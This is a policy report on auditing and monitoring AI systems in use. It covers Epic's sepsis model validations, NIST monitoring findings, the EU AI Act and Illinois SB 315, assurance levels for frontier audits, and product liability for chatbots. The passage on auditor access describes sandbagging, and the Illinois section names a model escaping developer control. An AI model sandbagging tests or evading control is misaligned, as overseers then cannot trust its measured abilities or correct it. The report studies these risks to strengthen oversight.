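The best-known outside check of an AI system already in use covered a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores patients' risk every 15 minutes. Epic built it with data from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

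*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The researchers compared the model's scores with a definition of sepsis based on medical records, and counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis.

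The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18 percent of patients but missed 67 percent of sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis.

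Epic disputed the findings. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is a fair point in the model's favour, since those patients had not received antibiotics in time. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which covers all thresholds.

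Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. It had used billing codes to identify cases and had dated onset from when clinicians intervened, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model trained this way can score well by recognising cases that doctors have already noticed. The study therefore shows that the developer's figure was a poor guide to how useful the model would be in this hospital, not that the model deteriorated after release.

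Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it in live use at four US health systems, with 227,091 patient encounters between 2023 and 2025 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The first version ran silently in the background for comparison.

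| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | Version 1, four systems, 2023–2025 | Version 2, four systems, 2023–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of sepsis cases flagged | 33 percent | 60 percent (set by the researchers) | 60 percent (set by the researchers) |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 12 percent | 7 to 14 percent | 13 to 26 percent |

The first column uses a different definition of sepsis, so the fairest comparison is between the other two. Version 2 did better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. Staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

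The results also show why each hospital needs its own test. To catch 60 percent of cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first had used 37, it would have missed many more patients. The 60 percent figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these were 30 percent of all sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42 percent of the total.

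Doctors could see the alerts, so the tool may have affected the evidence used to judge it. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. This would make the model look more accurate, while preventing sepsis would make it look less accurate. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which is somewhat reassuring. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

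As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used version 2, while more than 100 still used the original. Customers evidently may keep using an old version even after a critical audit is published and a better version is released.

### What practitioners find difficult

In March 2026 NIST published Rao and colleagues' report on monitoring as AI 800-4. The researchers held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal staff and outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted workshop comments and excerpts from the papers into six categories.

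| Category | What it asks | What the insurer might check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Error rate on questions about cover |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | How often the search tool times out |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? | Whether customers understand the answers |
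| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to obtain other customers' records |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether it gives the legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether customers stop making valid claims |

Practitioners worried more about how to measure functionality than about what to measure. They lacked baselines and thresholds, systematic ways to compare models, and reliable reference answers. They also found it hard to detect drift and expensive to track performance over long periods.

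The main difficulty with compliance was knowing what to monitor, because rules differ between places and keep changing. Participants also said many organisations do not check whether users break their terms of service, for example by adapting a model to produce child sexual abuse material. One asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many failures.

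These findings record what experts said was difficult, so they can't show how often monitoring fails or which method works best. The experts made relatively few comments about compliance, but that may reflect who attended. The report also leaves open how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as continuous monitoring for violations of a constraint, such as a maximum error rate or a limit on the gap between groups. Since nobody can observe every output or be sure of every grade, the auditor estimates the risk that the system is breaking the constraint. If the risk is too high, the company intervenes. The audit succeeds if the updated system then meets the constraint.

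Suppose the insurer's limit is an error rate of 2 percent. Twelve errors in 400 answers and 120 errors in 4,000 both give an estimated rate of 3 percent. But if the true rate were exactly 2 percent, a sample of 400 would contain 12 or more errors 11 percent of the time, while a sample of 4,000 would contain 120 or more less than once in 10,000 times. An auditor with the first result would therefore need a larger sample, but the second result justifies immediate action.

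The proposal is a position paper and includes no trial showing that companies using this approach make fewer errors. One method it recommends, Conformal Fairness, checks whether a model's statistical guarantees hold equally across groups. In the version shown, the audit data must be exchangeable with the data used to calibrate the model, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift can break that condition, so the auditor would have to check for drift separately.

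### Privacy and the limits of human review

A log detailed enough for an audit contains sensitive information, because customers tell the insurer's assistant about illnesses, burglaries and divorces. Even with names removed, the time of a conversation and the details of a claim can identify someone. Rao and colleagues cite research in which software for detecting personal information mostly missed sensitive material in sexually explicit conversations. They also note that companies may be unable to share logs legally without consent, which can prevent a developer from seeing the evidence needed to fix an error.

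Deleting logs quickly protects customers' privacy, but if the insurer deletes conversations after 30 days and discovers a wrong booklet after four months, it can't identify most of the customers it misled. A reasonable compromise is to store the text separately from customers' identities, let only a few people reconnect them, and keep both until the time to contest a claim has passed. The insurer can keep error counts and version numbers for much longer. Checking for discrimination requires even more sensitive data, such as ethnicity, which a small, separate team could hold.

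Reviewing all 200,000 monthly answers by hand, at three minutes each, would take 10,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 60 people. The weekly sample of 400 can estimate the error rate well enough to guide decisions, but it covers less than 1 percent of answers, so almost all wrong answers will reach customers without anyone at the insurer having read them.

Having staff approve every answer before it is sent would be slow and might not work well. At an error rate of 2 percent, a reviewer would see 49 correct answers for each wrong one and could easily stop reading carefully. The insurer should save advance approval for outputs that are costly or hard to reverse, such as refusing a claim. Software can check simple rules better than a tired reviewer can. For example, it can hold back any answer that gives a deadline other than 60 days for contesting a refusal, provided someone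 updates the number when the law changes.

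## Which laws require audits, and who may carry them out?

Few laws require an independent auditor to check an AI system for ordinary errors. The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to test and monitor them, but most of these developers are allowed to assess their own compliance. Illinois requires the largest AI developers to have yearly outside audits, but only of how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither law would likely cover the insurer's home-insurance assistant.

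| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Illinois SB 315, audit duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to comply | Mainly developers, whatever their size | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What the check covers | Accuracy, data, risk management, human oversight and security | The developer's compliance with its duties on a published safety framework |
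| Who checks | Usually the developer | An independent third party, every year |
| When the duty starts | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 1 January 2028 at the earliest |
| Main harms in view | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, including discrimination | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |

### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

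The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. Some medical devices meet this description. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not home insurance.

A developer may decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer can't do this if the system profiles people. It has to record its reasons and register the system, so a regulator can challenge the decision, but nobody has to approve it first.

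Under the consolidated law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that develops a tool for ranking job applicants has to identify the tool's foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduce them. It has to repeat this process throughout the tool's life. It also has to test the tool before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined before testing began.

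The tool must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently. The Act sets no minimum figure, but the developer must declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions, so employers can check it. If the instructions declare 90 percent and an employer finds that only 320 of 400 outputs are correct, the shortfall is extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

The developer also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures that cover, among other things, which tests it runs before, during and after development, how often it runs them and who is responsible. It has to keep the technical documentation for ten years but may be able to delete the tool's logs after six months, so an applicant who challenges a rejection after a year might find no record of the decision.

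Before selling the tool, the developer has to complete a conformity assessment. Some systems need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before release |
| --- | --- |
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and credit scoring | The developer |
| Biometric systems that fully follow official EU standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
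| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a regulator for some public-sector uses |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The hiring tool's developer can therefore approve its own product. If it later makes an unplanned change that affects compliance, it has to repeat the assessment. A product manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor merely because the product contains high-risk AI.

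Self-assessment is cheaper than an outside audit, and the developer knows the system best, but the developer also wants to sell the product. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification, because commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. The AI Act's main safeguard is inspection after release. Regulators can demand full access to the developer's documentation and to its training and test data. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess compliance and the other evidence has proved insufficient. These powers give developers a reason to keep honest records if inspections are frequent enough to concern them.

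### Monitoring and incident reports

After releasing the hiring tool, its developer has to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints is not enough. Some of the data may have to come from employers, because they see the applications and the tool's rankings. The Act does not specify how many outputs to check or how often, so the developer has to work out sample sizes and alarms itself.

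The developer must report a serious incident to the authorities immediately after establishing a likely link to the AI system. The final deadline depends on the incident.

| Incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

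Serious incidents also include violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify, but a wrong answer about an office's opening hours would not. The developer has to investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. An investigator who wants to find the fault by changing one part at a time should therefore work on a copy of the system.

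### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI, most of which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Under the original dates, companies would have had to prove compliance without the standards that explain how to do it.

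The articles on monitoring and incident reports have no new starting date. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The monitoring and reporting duties will probably have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

The amendment also made monitoring plans more flexible. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. Developers still need a monitoring plan, but they can design it around their own products. Regulators may find it harder to compare plans or to show that one is inadequate.

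Systems already on the market get a longer exemption. If the developer first sells its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A significant design change after 2 December ends the exemption. The exemption therefore rewards developers for releasing products early and then leaving the design alone, even if a new design would make fewer errors. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

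The amendment could make audits easier because deployers may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if they meet strict conditions. For instance, they must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not work, and delete the sensitive data afterwards. The amendment does not require these bias checks.

It also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose developer built both the model and the product. The AI Office can inspect offices, order access to a system and appoint independent auditors. For AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, it will start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires.

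### Illinois and catastrophic risk

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act covers risks from "frontier" models, which it defines by the amount of computation used to train them. The risks are that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control, if the harm would exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

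From 2028, large developers must publish a framework that states which capabilities they consider dangerous, what they do about them and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must then hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier safety. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, they must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

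Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor examines compliance with the Act's obligations. DLA Piper (2026) quotes narrower wording that refers to compliance with the section on safety frameworks. On that reading, the auditor might not have to check whether the developer reported incidents within the required 72 hours. The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls", a term the Act does not define.

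Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model's ability to help make biological weapons, and to withhold any model that scores above 80. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the test, recorded the score honestly and followed its rule. But if a model that scores 60 is already dangerous, the developer could follow its framework and still release it. The auditor has to recommend better "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", but it is unclear whether this includes recommending a lower threshold.

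The audit would also reveal very little about everyday mistakes. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an earlier version of the bill, defines a framework as a developer's protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a model could misstate insurance cover in one answer out of ten without its developer breaching the framework.

Even so, the law goes further than those in California and New York, which also cover frontier developers. Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. Penalties for a large developer can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty is about the price of one thorough audit, based on estimates by Brundage and colleagues. A developer that skipped its first audit might therefore lose little money, though it would face bad publicity,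 and a larger penalty if it skipped another.

### Other states and Congress

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies that use AI for ordinary decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and insurance, to carry out impact assessments. These are written analyses of whom a system might harm and how the company limits the risk. Colorado replaced that law with SB 26-189, which dropped the assessments. Companies would have assessed themselves rather than being audited by outsiders, but the assessments could have prompted them to look for discrimination before anyone sued. One local exception is New York City, which requires bias audits of hiring tools.

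California's SB 813 and AB 1405 cover standards for auditors' work and a register of auditors. The register helps companies find an auditor, but being listed doesn't make an auditor competent. Virginia's HB 797 ordered a study.

Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. That opposition alone doesn't invalidate the law, but Congress could override (preempt) it with a federal statute, or a court could strike it down. Developers preparing for 2028 need to track federal bills such as the FRONTIER Act, because Congress could replace Illinois's audit duty with a national one or remove it.

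### What different auditors can find

Internal teams carry out most of the EU's conformity assessments, and paid outside firms will probably carry out Illinois's audits. Regulators and academic researchers can also audit AI systems. Regulators can compel a company to hand over evidence and don't depend on it for income. But Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, arguing that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to follow rapid changes in the technology. Still, British and American government institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

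Researchers can investigate products that companies do not want examined, and can publish the results. But most have only the same access as ordinary users, and some fear legal trouble if their tests break a product's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", which would legally protect researchers who test in good faith and follow recognised practices.

What an auditor can find depends heavily on access. Suppose a researcher suspects that the insurer's assistant wrongly tells customers their policies don't cover hail. With only query access, the researcher can ask 500 questions about hail and compare the replies with the policy booklets. This can prove that the assistant makes the error but can't show how many customers received a wrong answer, because the researcher doesn't know what customers ask or which policies they hold.

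With documents and logs, an auditor can estimate the error rate from a random sample of real answers and check whether the insurer ignored complaints or reported only its best test results. Because the insurer decides what to log, the auditor should compare the records with other evidence, such as staff interviews and the number of conversations on the model supplier's monthly bill.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can examine the numbers the model learned in training and those it computes while answering. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to reveal abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. This helps when a model may be "sandbagging", which means performing worse in a test than it could. It would add little in the hail case, where the most likely cause is an outdated booklet or a faulty search. Logs are usually more useful than internals for investigating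 ordinary errors.

Developers have good reasons to limit deep access, because a leak could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on computers that prevent them from copying the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that protects both the model and the auditor's questions, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

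### Four levels of assurance

An audit report should make clear how much the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Auditors mostly look for honest mistakes and carelessness at the lower levels, and also try to rule out deliberate deception at the higher ones.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
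| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months with several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in the company's documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with samples of logs, computing records and detailed safety documents, plus interviews with staff | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, and broken internal rules | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
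| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all models, decisions and relevant staff | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

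The costs are very uncertain, and the paper gives one estimate for the top two levels together. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, and the paper lists that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

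Illinois's law does not refer to these levels, but AAL-1 seems too weak for the audit it requires. An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts the company's own account, while the Illinois auditor has to determine whether a developer follows its framework. To do that, the auditor needs decision records and interviews, as at AAL-2.

The levels also help auditors avoid judging a whole company by one product. A developer may have a carefully tested public chatbot and a more capable internal system with fewer restrictions. An audit of the chatbot could be accurate and still miss the more dangerous system. A company may also protect its public service well but guard the underlying model poorly, so a thief could run the model without any of the chatbot's filters.

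These levels are less useful for everyday errors. The proposal concentrates on large harms and does not discuss audits of companies that only use other developers' systems. It compares its risk categories with 300 recorded AI incidents, and the few kinds of incident it leaves out include those without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. Deloitte's false references would probably be excluded for the same reason. The insurer's auditor could still borrow the main idea and state in the report whether the evidence came from queries, logs or interviews.

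### Lessons from financial auditing

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine a company's secrets without publishing them, but such audits can fail. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Such an auditor risks its own business if it reports that a client has failed an audit.

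The risk may be greater in AI, because few companies train frontier models and each would be an important client. The proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before auditors take jobs with companies they have audited, and standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Illinois could arrange this fairly easily. Its emergency management agency may already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, so the legislature could let the agency collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditors.

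An auditor also needs a reason to be thorough. The penalties that Levi and colleagues describe apply to the developer, not to a careless auditor. If auditors risk nothing, the cheapest and least thorough will win business. But if one missed fault could make an auditor liable for a billion-dollar disaster, competent firms might refuse the work or fill their reports with disclaimers. A reasonable compromise is to hold auditors responsible for failing to follow professional standards, but not for every fault they miss.

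In the US, a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The EU already has part of such a system. National authorities can suspend a notified body and order it to withdraw certificates it should not have issued, and the Commission can investigate the body's competence.

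Supervision doesn't solve the shortage of auditors. A frontier audit may require experts in machine learning, computer security, biology and company decision-making. Few firms have all of them, so a lead auditor may have to hire several specialist teams. The EU faces a similar problem with products. Its amendment lets notified bodies that already assess some regulated products assess high-risk AI until 28 January 2028 without first completing the new designation process, if they meet certain requirements. This should reduce delays, but an expert in medical devices doesn't necessarily know how to test a machine-learning model.

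The public often thinks that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less, a mismatch known as the "expectations gap". AI audit reports could mislead people in the same way. An AAL-1 auditor might accurately report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A customer could easily take this to mean that the system is safe.

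### Should audits be compulsory?

Voluntary audits tend to attract careful developers rather than the careless ones that need them more. A careless developer can make the same safety claims without paying for an audit or risking the delay it may cause to a release. Compulsory audits remove that advantage. They also cover companies that would otherwise avoid testing because the results might help someone sue them, and they let thousands of customers rely on one examination of confidential evidence that they could not obtain themselves.

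Waiting for clear proof of harm can be dangerous. The US made approval of new drugs compulsory only after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues hope that AI companies will accept outside audits before a comparable disaster. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows. Their argument about incentives doesn't depend on that interest, but their optimism about what auditors can achieve deserves some caution.

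Cost is a weak objection for the companies that Illinois covers. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2 percent of that revenue. For a software company with $5 million in revenue, even an AAL-1 audit would cost 6 to 12 percent. But most systems don't need such an elaborate audit. The insurer's main release test needs only about 100 hours of grading.

A more serious objection is that auditing standards are immature. The EU postponed its rules largely because standards were late, and Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, though the field has hardly any. Until better standards exist, two competent auditors could examine the same developer and reach different conclusions. Auditors may also check paperwork instead of whether a test could have detected the danger. Compulsory audits could speed up work on standards by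 creating demand for them, but reports from the first few years would deserve less trust.

An audit that gives false assurance could do more harm than no audit. If an employer stops checking a hiring tool because it passed, the audit may increase the number of unfair rejections. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring auditors to report what they could not examine, and by keeping companies liable for harm even after they pass an audit.

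Compulsory outside audits are easiest to justify where the possible harm is very large, as in the cases Illinois's law covers, or where the people affected can't detect it. A rejected job applicant, for example, can't see how the hiring tool treated thousands of others, yet the AI Act lets the tool's developer assess it without an outside auditor. A yearly outside audit is harder to justify for an assistant that answers questions about home insurance. Requiring error limits, tests against them and logs would cost less, and a regulator could inspect the results when complaints suggested a problem.

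## How do these duties compare with a manufacturer's?

A company whose AI system injures someone or damages their property can face much the same liability as a company that sells a faulty ladder. EU law makes this explicit for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. But most AI errors in this report cost people only money, and product liability law generally doesn't cover such losses. A manufacturer's duties are still a useful model for audits, because they begin before the sale and continue after it.

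### Duties before and after sale

Before selling a ladder, a manufacturer has to design it to be reasonably safe, test it and warn buyers about any remaining dangers, such as overloading. A warning generally doesn't excuse a danger that a reasonable change in the design would have removed.

Courts in many US states require a manufacturer to issue a further warning after the sale if it learns, or should have learned, of a substantial danger and can reach the people at risk at a reasonable cost. They rarely impose a duty to recall, which usually comes from a statute or a regulator. Manufacturers of consumer products must also report to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard.

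An injured person can sue a manufacturer for negligence, which concerns the company's conduct, or in many cases under strict liability, which concerns the product. Suppose a bottling plant inspects every bottle with good equipment, but one in ten million leaves with a hairline crack and explodes. The plant would probably win a negligence case because it took reasonable care, but it would lose under strict liability because the bottle was defective. Its inspection records would help it defend the negligence case, but under strict liability inspections help mainly by preventing explosions.

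### Three US tests for one dangerous answer

Suppose a customer with a flooded basement asks the insurer's assistant whether it is safe to switch the electricity back on. The assistant says yes, although the booklet tells customers to wait for an electrician, and the customer gets a severe shock. US law has separate tests for defects in manufacturing, design and warnings.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was. The assistant would have such a defect if one server was still running an old version without the developer's safety instructions. The test is poorly suited to a case where every server ran the right version and the model happened to produce a bad answer. The customer could argue that nobody intended that answer, but a court would probably treat the case as one about design, since the results of a bad design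 are also unintended.

To prove a design defect, claimants in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger. Suppose an assistant gives 20 dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions about electricity. If the developer instead has it respond to these questions with a page written by an electrician, only one dangerous answer remains, because the software fails to recognise that one question is about electricity. The change is cheap, so the result is strong evidence of a defect, and it may come from the company's own audit. Some states, including California, also let claimants win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, though it isn't yet clear what ordinary consumers expect of a chatbot.

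A warning claim depends on whether reasonable instructions would have reduced the danger. A line under the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes would not warn the customer that this mistake could be fatal. A notice next to the answer, warning the customer not to touch the fuse box, might have prevented the injury. But software that can detect when such a notice is needed could also block the answer, so the customer's design claim is probably stronger.

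The legal standards for design and warning defects both depend on what is reasonable. In practice they are close to negligence, even in states that classify them as strict liability. The company's testing therefore matters a great deal in both kinds of claim.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Courts have traditionally not treated the information in a publication as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeals court held that a publisher was not strictly liable for the contents of an encyclopedia after two people relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court suggested that software that fails to do its job might be different. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours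 instead of two to five minutes.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested how far this reasoning applies to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that he had become dependent on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court reviewed that distinction.

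The distinction affects how the customer with the flooded basement should present the case. If the customer argues that the answer was wrong, the claim resembles the one about the mushroom book. Arguing that the assistant had no safeguard for questions about electricity makes it a claim about the software's design. An auditor who tests the answers but doesn't record which safeguards were in place would miss the evidence most relevant to the design claim.

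Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted over 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI in June 2026. Florida had become the first state to sue the company, alleging that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Stan also reports that courts have rejected chatbot companies' defences under Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. These lawsuits concern deaths and other severe harm, so even if the claimants win, the rulings may do little for someone who lost money because of a wrong answer about insurance.

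### What the new EU directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaced the EU's 1985 product liability rules. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. "Product" now includes software. The full adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), begins with recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law. According to the recitals, software is a product even if customers only access it through the cloud, and an AI system's provider counts as its manufacturer.

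A company that sells a system under its own name is also a manufacturer. If the insurer launched the assistant under its own brand, the customer could claim from the insurer and from the supplier of a defective model inside the assistant. No contract can limit what they owe the customer, so the $50,000 cap in the insurer's contract would affect only how the companies split the compensation.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, including some misuse, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Listing every possible danger in a warning does not make an unsafe product safe.

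The recitals also exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that the answer about electricity is only information, like the horseradish advice. The customer could reply, with good reason, that a newspaper prints a fixed text, while the assistant generates its answer by running software. According to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". Courts will have to settle this, which will determine how much dangerous advice the directive covers.

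### Evidence and presumptions

Customers rarely know how an AI system works, so if a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents from its existing records and present them in an understandable form. In several situations, the court must also presume that part of the customer's case is true, although the company can try to disprove it.

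| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The developer withholds its tests on questions about electricity |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | A medical AI system lacks the logs that EU law requires |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | A defect | A heating assistant turns the boiler up when told to turn it off |
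| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the harm | A customer gets a shock after the assistant approves switching on the power |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | The customer would have to explain the inner workings of a model |

The presumption about safety rules strengthens the AI Act's testing duties. Once those duties apply, a developer that skips a required test of a high-risk system may have to answer to injured people as well as to a regulator. A developer that ran no tests where none were required may have nothing to disclose, much like Workday when it told the court that no data existed. But without test results, the developer will struggle to disprove any of the other presumptions.

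Companies may also struggle to keep audits confidential, even if they involve their lawyers. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that many member states don't treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. A US company might therefore have to disclose an audit in a European court even if it could withhold the same audit in a US court.

### Responsibility for updates

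A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The EU's Product Liability Directive removes this defence for defects in software that the manufacturer still controls, including those caused by an update or by a missing safety update. A manufacturer has control if it is able to supply updates. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply them, but a developer that doesn't fix a known danger may have to pay for the injuries.

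Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but the argument fails if the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone would have revealed it. If outside researchers had published a way to make assistants give dangerous advice about electricity, the developer could not excuse itself by saying it had never read their work. Member states may restrict this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it.

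The old rules still apply to products already on the market by 8 December 2026. But an assistant released in October 2026 could come under the new rules if an update, or its own continued learning, changed it substantially. It would then count as a new product, with a new ten-year limit on claims. Developers therefore need to record what each update changed and when.

### Which losses count

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, along with the costs that follow from them, such as lost wages. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Companies can't claim for their own losses. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, and therefore much bad AI advice, however careless the company behind it was.

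| AI error | Does the directive cover the loss? |
| --- | --- |
| The assistant approves switching on the power, and the customer gets a shock | Yes, if the court treats the answer as a defect in the software |
| An AI agent deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes |
| The assistant wrongly denies hail cover, and the customer never claims | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A hiring tool rejects an applicant because of age | No, discrimination alone is not enough |
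| The assistant reveals another customer's claim | No, but data protection law may provide compensation |

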